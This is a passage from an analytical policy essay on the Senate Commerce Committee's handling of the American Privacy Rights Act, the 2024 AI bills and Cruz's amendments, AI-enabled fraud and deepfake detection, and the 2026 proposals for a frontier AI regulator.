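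Reed was more cautious in his written testimony than in his oral statement, writing only that the exemption "could potentially" have this effect. He also acknowledged that many state laws exempt small businesses. The bicycle shop might therefore be exempt everywhere, but it would have to check all the laws to be sure. Reed proposed covering small firms but giving them lighter duties and an approved compliance program, which seems sensible. Calo also favored a tiered system.

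Reed's second objection was to private lawsuits. If a small company receives a letter demanding $50,000 for a privacy violation, and fighting the claim would cost $150,000, it will probably pay even if the claim is worthless. APRA would reduce this pressure to settle by requiring people to give notice before suing, sometimes giving companies a chance to fix the problem, and usually limiting damages to actual losses. Some pressure would remain, because defending a case costs money whatever the damages are, and a company that lost might also have to pay the other side's legal fees.

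Reed's two objections also partly conflict. Firms not covered by APRA would generally face no private suits under it, so the exemption he disliked would have protected many of his members from the lawsuits he feared. Those lawsuits would become a serious problem for such firms mainly if Congress brought the firms under the law, as he asked.

Reed also worried about a blanket ban on sensitive inferences. Health agencies need to identify people who lack good food, internet access or telemedicine, and AI can help. This is a good argument against a ban, but Calo had instead asked for inferences to carry the same obligations as collected data. APRA would also have treated organizations that follow the federal health privacy law as compliant for the data that law covers. Reed's concern is stronger for health projects outside that law, where asking thousands of people for consent could be impractical.

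### Does regulation hold companies back?

Cruz presented the issue at the hearing as a choice between American and European approaches. He said the US and EU economies were about the same size in 1993, and that the US economy was now nearly 50% larger. He again credited the difference partly to the hands-off policy of the 1990s.

Even if the figures are right, they don't isolate the effect of regulation. A gap of that size means the US grew about 1.3 percentage points faster per year for 31 years. Its population also grew faster, the EU gained and lost members, and exchange rates moved. Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect only in 2018, 25 years into that period, although Europe had weaker data rules before then. Reed later gave Cruz much more direct evidence in a written answer, citing a 2018 National Bureau of Economic Research paper which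 found that venture investment in EU technology companies fell by more than half shortly after the GDPR took effect. But the paper measures a short-run change in investment, and a privacy law could still be worth some lost investment.

Cruz also objected that APRA gave the FTC too much power and threatened free speech. He was partly right about the FTC. The Congressional Research Service found that APRA would not let the agency write rules on everything in the law, but it could add categories of sensitive data, set security requirements and open a large new bureau. Cruz called official concern about bias and discrimination "code for speech police", but a ban on discriminatory uses of personal data seems unlikely to silence anyone. He did not make the more serious First Amendment argument that selling data and targeting advertisements are themselves forms of speech.

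J.D. Vance, then an Ohio senator and now vice president, noticed that the heads of large technology companies often came to Congress asking for AI safety rules, and suspected that such rules would protect them from new competitors. Reed agreed that big companies can afford compliance departments and small ones can't. Kak was just as worried about dominant companies, but thought limits on reusing data would reduce their advantage, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon already hold data on billions of people. Which effect is larger depends on how Congress writes the law. A rule that lets companies reuse data whenever their customers consent would favor those with the most customers, while a strict limit on reuse would hurt those companies the most.

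Calo replied to Cruz that distrust is what holds innovation back. He cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 81% of Americans expected AI companies to use their information in ways that would make them uncomfortable. But the survey measured what people expect, and people often keep using products they distrust. Calo himself testified that thousands were confiding in AI "therapists" with few privacy safeguards. To support his argument, he would need evidence that people avoid AI products because of privacy concerns, or use them more where privacy law is stricter.

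He also said that the EU does not let data flow freely to the US because it considers American privacy law inadequate. This was somewhat out of date, since the EU has allowed transfers to American companies that join a special privacy framework since July 2023.

### Who should make the rules?

Roger Wicker, who had chaired the committee before Cantwell, quoted Calo's testimony that it was "unrealistic and wasteful" to expect companies to follow a patchwork of state laws. He asked whether letting a state such as California go further than the federal law would recreate that patchwork. Calo answered that ideally Congress would set a minimum and states could add to it, but that companies would find it very difficult to run large global systems differently in each state. Wicker then asked who would decide which of two laws was more protective, and Reed agreed that this was the central problem.

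Cantwell then said that Calo's testimony was "quite clear" in calling for federal preemption, but he preferred a federal minimum in principle and gave it up for practical reasons. The California Privacy Protection Agency had opposed APRA's preemption of state law, arguing that Congress should set "a floor" and not "a ceiling". It feared losing its draft rules on automated decision systems, which would let people opt out of having their data used to train such systems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought APRA preempted too little.

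After the hearing, Cantwell told reporters she hoped to mark up APRA in late July, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August* (2024). She said "one person" in the House had concerns, apparently meaning Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader. The opposition was wider than that. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported in *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain* that many Republicans on the House committee disliked the private right of action. Civil rights and privacy groups had also attacked the bill, according to The Record's *As backlash mounts, data privacy bill markup is canceled*. Removing the civil rights section had lost the bill support on the left without winning over the right.

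The Senate committee never marked up APRA. The House bill expired in January 2025, and nobody had reintroduced it by February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *American Privacy Rights Act*.

House Republicans introduced their own privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, in 2026. It would override state privacy laws and leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general, with no private right of action, according to IAPP's *SECURE Data Act*. Republicans would get the preemption they had wanted from APRA without accepting the private lawsuits Cantwell had wanted in return. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argued in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* that the bill lacked real data minimization and would cap protections nationwide below even the weakest state law.

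In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. Cruz rewrote the provision in the Senate to tie it to federal broadband money. Cantwell objected that states would have to choose between protecting consumers and building broadband networks, and she joined Blackburn in an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for the amendment on July 1, 2025.

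Cantwell's position was consistent with her support for APRA, which would have replaced state privacy laws with a national one. The moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without putting a national law in their place. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not itself preempt those laws, which would still take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

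## The committee's AI votes and the fraud hearing, July to November 2024

On July 31, 2024, almost three weeks after the privacy hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee approved ten AI bills at a markup. APRA was not on the agenda. Most of the bills would have directed federal agencies to run tests, write guidance, fund research or teach people about AI. Only two would have put substantial new duties on companies.

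### The bills

Cantwell and Todd Young's Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The institute, a new body within NIST, tested AI models and wrote voluntary guidance. It existed because of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The next president could cancel that order, and the Republican platform promised to do so, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

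The committee-approved text of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) would have given the institute little power over companies. The institute could assess models using only public information and whatever developers volunteered. Developers would decide which of their information was confidential, and the institute could publish confidential information only in aggregated, anonymous form. The bill gave NIST's director no new enforcement authority.

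NIST and the Energy Department would also have run testbeds, or facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests, partly using the national laboratories' computers. Testers would have given priority to security, including whether a model could carry out cyberattacks by itself or add to chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Developers could have submitted their general-purpose models voluntarily.

The bill Cantwell introduced in April had more consumer protection. It would have had the institute write voluntary guidelines on respecting privacy and other rights, documenting training data, and tracking incidents in which AI caused harm. The committee's version dropped all three, although witnesses in 2023 had asked for something like the guidelines on training data and incidents. It is unclear who wanted the cuts.

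Hickenlooper's VET AI Act grew out of his proposal for independent audits of AI systems. It would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for companies checking their own models and for outsiders checking them, according to Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024). Ramayya Krishnan and Amba Kak had both asked the committee for outside checks. A developer with something to hide could have declined an audit, but a bank choosing between two audited loan-screening models could still have compared the reports more easily if both auditors had followed the same guidelines.

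John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. It came closest to the law that Victoria Espinel had requested in 2023. The bill would have required companies to disclose AI-generated content and report on "high-impact" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or insurance. Companies deploying "critical-impact" AI, a separate category, would have had to carry out detailed risk assessments, according to Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. Mintz wrote that the TAKE IT DOWN Act was the only one of the ten bills that would change substantive law, but the duties listed in Mintz's own summary of the Thune–Klobuchar bill seem to contradict that.

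The CREATE AI Act, which passed 19 to 7, would have set up a national pool of AI resources for researchers and students, many of whom could not afford the computing power that large companies have. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) approved the other nine bills by voice vote, so there is no count of the votes against them. Those nine also covered AI education, small-business training, a public awareness campaign, more testbeds, American participation in standards bodies, and sexual deepfakes.

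### Cruz and the AI Safety Institute

Cruz's opening statement, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, accused AI companies of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit themselves. He said they exaggerated the dangers of their products, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauded the resulting bureaucracy because it kept out competitors. He said real innovation would move to China, and he wanted AI laws to be "incremental and targeted".

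He also distrusted NIST. According to MeriTalk, he complained that Biden's order had NIST guiding other agencies and private industry in developing standards "by which to regulate AI". He objected that NIST's guidance on generative AI listed misinformation, environmental harm and amplification of historical biases among the technology's risks. He said the bill would make permanent a "radical AI Safety Institute" run by political officials and people from large technology companies.

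Cruz was right that voluntary guidance can become regulation in practice. If bank examiners began asking whether lenders followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, few banks would ignore the framework, even though Congress had never voted on its contents. The bill's enforcement clause would not have prevented this, because it applied only to NIST.

His argument about capture is weaker against this bill. A start-up could have ignored the institute's tests without legal penalty, and would have been at a disadvantage only if customers or regulators came to expect them. He also did not oppose all government help with standards. At the same markup, he praised a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn to strengthen the American position in international standards bodies.

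Cantwell and Young presented the institute as a way for government and industry to agree on voluntary standards and keep the US ahead in AI. More than 45 companies and organizations had urged the committee to pass the bill, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were among the supporters. Their support is better evidence that the bill would have placed little burden on them than that it would have made their models safer.

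### Which of Cruz's amendments passed?

Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, and news reports differed on the results. Axios reported that several failed, Transformer reported that several passed, and MeriTalk reported that at least one passed. The text the committee sent to the full Senate resolves most of these differences.

Cruz's most ambitious proposals are not in the bill. Axios reported before the markup that one would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations arising from Biden's order and similar documents. The House passed a moratorium of the same length in 2025, but it covered state AI laws, while Cruz's would have restrained federal agencies. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), Cruz also tried and failed to remove the institute from the bill and to bar the president from regulating AI without an act of Congress.

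Section 304 of the approved text matches an amendment by Cruz. It would have required the White House to forbid federal agencies from promoting a list of ideas, including that the United States is fundamentally racist. The text restricts agencies' policies and has no rule for what a chatbot may say, although IT Brew (2024) described it as a restriction on what generative AI could promote. Section 305 would have required outside fellows and contractors to certify that they were not doing work reserved for government employees, and mandated annual audits of who was paying them. This fits Cruz's complaint about people from technology companies working in government, so it was probably his too.

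The last items on section 304's list would have mattered most for AI policy. Agencies could not have recommended that developers design systems to prevent disparate impacts, which are worse results for a protected group even without any intent to discriminate, or encouraged companies to assess those impacts before using a system. If the two neighborhoods with the 18-point gap in loan approvals differed mainly in race, NIST probably could not have advised the bank to look for the gap, even in voluntary guidance. A breach of lending law would have been more likely to go unnoticed.

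Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, said the amendment gutted the executive order and "any future action" by the government on AI. This was overstated, since agencies could still have tested models for cyberattack capabilities or security flaws, but it fairly described the effect on policy about bias.

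Cantwell accepted the amendment, though she could have opposed it. A committee spokesperson said that she did not want to give Cruz "a platform to amplify divisive rhetoric" or delay the other bills, and that there would be many chances to fix the text. Her AI bill still contained section 304 when she reported it to the Senate on December 18. The bill would have stopped agencies from recommending tests for some forms of discrimination, although Cantwell had taken a stand against discrimination in 2023.

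### The November fraud hearing

By the time Hickenlooper's subcommittee met on November 19, Republicans had won the presidency and a Senate majority, and Democrats had about six weeks left in control of the chamber. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025), Hickenlooper named five bills he hoped would become law "in the coming weeks": the Future of AI Innovation Act, the VET AI Act, the Thune–Klobuchar bill, the COPIED Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The committee had not yet voted on COPIED, Cantwell's bill on provenance and creators' rights.

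Blackburn cited FTC figures showing that losses to scams had risen by $1 billion in a year, to $10 billion, and said AI was driving much of this. The total covers fraud of every kind, so it can't show how much of the increase came from AI.

Justin Brookman, director of technology policy at the nonprofit Consumer Reports, had better evidence of how AI changes the economics of a scam. In *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, Brookman (2024) cited research in which AI cut the cost of a personalized phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents. Suppose one recipient in a thousand falls for such a message and loses $500. Each message then earns the scammer an average of 50 cents. The scammer would lose $4.10 per message at the old cost but make 38 cents at the new one, and so would have a reason to send millions.

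Brookman also passed on stories from Consumer Reports members who had heard what sounded like a relative begging for money. One man who fell for such a call had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work. These accounts show how convincing the calls are, but AI may not have produced every voice. Scammers were impersonating grandchildren long before voice cloning, and frightened people can mistake a stranger's voice for a relative's.

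His remedies included stronger enforcement agencies and clearer rules on what platforms are responsible for. Consumer Reports had been asking Congress since 2021 to increase the FTC's funding and restore one of the agency's powers to recover money for defrauded consumers, which the Supreme Court had taken away that April. Without that power, the FTC can win a case and still have trouble getting victims their money back.

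A larger FTC would still struggle to find anonymous callers overseas, so the companies selling voice-cloning tools are an easier target. Consumer Reports tested six of these tools and reported in March 2025 that four had no technical check that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. A tool could require the speaker to read a new sentence aloud, which would hinder someone who has only a clip from social media. Criminals could switch to open-source software, but that takes more skill than paying for an online service.

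### Provenance and detection

Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warned the subcommittee against focusing only on AI models. A sexual deepfake involves the person who makes it, the tool, the site that distributes it, the search engine that finds it, and the payment and cloud companies that keep the business running. He wanted "reasonable and proportional interventions" at every stage from creation to distribution, and dismissed as self-serving the claims that guardrails would destroy innovation.

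Farid cited studies in which people did no better than guessing at spotting AI-made faces, and correctly identified cloned voices as AI only 60% of the time. He saw a role for both provenance records and detection software, and put the accuracy of good detectors at about 90–95%. He co-founded GetReal, which sells deepfake detection, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

An accuracy of 95% is much less useful than it sounds when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, 1% of them are fake, and the detector is equally accurate on real and fake items. It will flag 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine uploads, so about five in six flags will be wrong.

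| Detector accuracy | Fakes flagged | Genuine uploads flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

A platform that deleted everything its detector flagged would therefore remove far more genuine material than fake. The same detector would be much more useful to an investigator with 1,000 suspicious recordings, half of them fake. It would correctly flag 475 of the fakes and wrongly flag 25 genuine recordings.

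Detectors may perform worse outside the laboratory than Farid's range suggests. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested them on deepfakes that had circulated online. Open-source detectors scored 45–50% lower on a standard performance measure than they had on older test sets. Commercial products did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Detectors and generators have both changed since then, so neither Farid's figure nor this one reliably shows how well a product on sale in late 2026 would perform.

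Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic argued for C2PA, the standard for signed provenance records. Truepic sells provenance services, so it would gain from wider use of the standard. The case for C2PA is strongest where the recipient can refuse anything without a signature. For example, an insurer can require customers to photograph a damaged car with an app that signs the picture. The case is weaker for phone scams, where a grandmother who gets a call from someone crying and claiming to be her grandson would do better to hang up and call his parents.

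Neither technology would have done much for Francesca, the daughter of the fourth witness, Dorota Mani. Francesca was 14 in October 2023, when boys at her New Jersey high school used AI to make nude images of girls there. Mani said the school's only punishment was a brief suspension for one boy. The pictures humiliated the girls even though everyone involved may have known they were fake. Mani wanted laws and school policies with real consequences.

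The frequency of such cases is difficult to estimate. Farid cited a survey of 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said they were victims of nonconsensual intimate imagery and 1.8% admitted creating it. He called these figures a lower bound because victims may not know and perpetrators may not confess. His reasoning is plausible, but careless answers can also inflate percentages this small.

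### What became of the bills

None of Hickenlooper's five bills became law before the Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Cantwell did not formally report the Future of AI Innovation Act or the Thune–Klobuchar bill until December 18 (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, 2024), and neither got a vote in the full Senate. The VET AI Act and the CREATE AI Act lapsed too. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had raised the possibility of adding AI bills to the annual defense bill, but the final version did not authorize the institute.

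The TAKE IT DOWN Act, sponsored by Cruz and Klobuchar, came closest. The Senate passed it on December 3, 2024, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex, but the House did not act in time. The two senators reintroduced it in January 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

The law makes it a crime to publish such images or threaten to, although Hickenlooper had described the bill as making it a crime to create or distribute them. It covers real images as well as AI-made ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a minor. Platforms must also remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. That duty took effect on May 19, 2026, and the FTC enforces it.

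In a case like Francesca Mani's, the removal rule would probably matter more than the threat of prison, because federal prosecutors rarely charge 14-year-olds. The rule's main weakness is that it encourages platforms to remove too much, since they risk FTC action if they leave up an illegal image but are protected if they remove a lawful one in good faith. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people would use false complaints to get lawful material taken down. The law also doesn't cover the tools that make the images, an important part of the chain Farid described. A separate bill from Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would let victims sue people who produce or distribute the images. It passed the Senate on January 13, 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

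Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but the AI Safety Institute survived. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also wanted it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Its testing priorities resemble those in the 2024 bill, and Cruz got the retreat from bias policy he wanted without section 304. A House bill before the current U.S. Congress has a section on the center.

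### The 2026 proposals for a frontier AI regulator

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that go much further than anything the committee approved in 2024, though none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department for the most capable models (frontier AI), set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

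The proposals differ in how much they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

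Under the 2024 bill, a developer could have refused to let the AI Safety Institute test its model and still released it. The new proposals would remove that choice in the most dangerous cases. They would do less about the everyday harms discussed at Cantwell's hearings, because a bank's loan-screening model is unlikely to count as frontier AI and a scammer can clone a voice with a fairly simple model.

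Cruz's warning about regulatory capture is a stronger objection to prior approval than it was to voluntary tests, because OpenAI could wait for a decision more easily than a new competitor could. But few small companies train frontier models, so the burden would fall mostly on large developers and their best-funded challengers.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. APRA would have preempted state laws in exchange for a national standard, and without that trade, Republican votes may be harder to win. A Senate bill creating a regulator in the Commerce Department would probably go to the Commerce Committee, where Cruz, as chairman, largely decides which bills get a markup.
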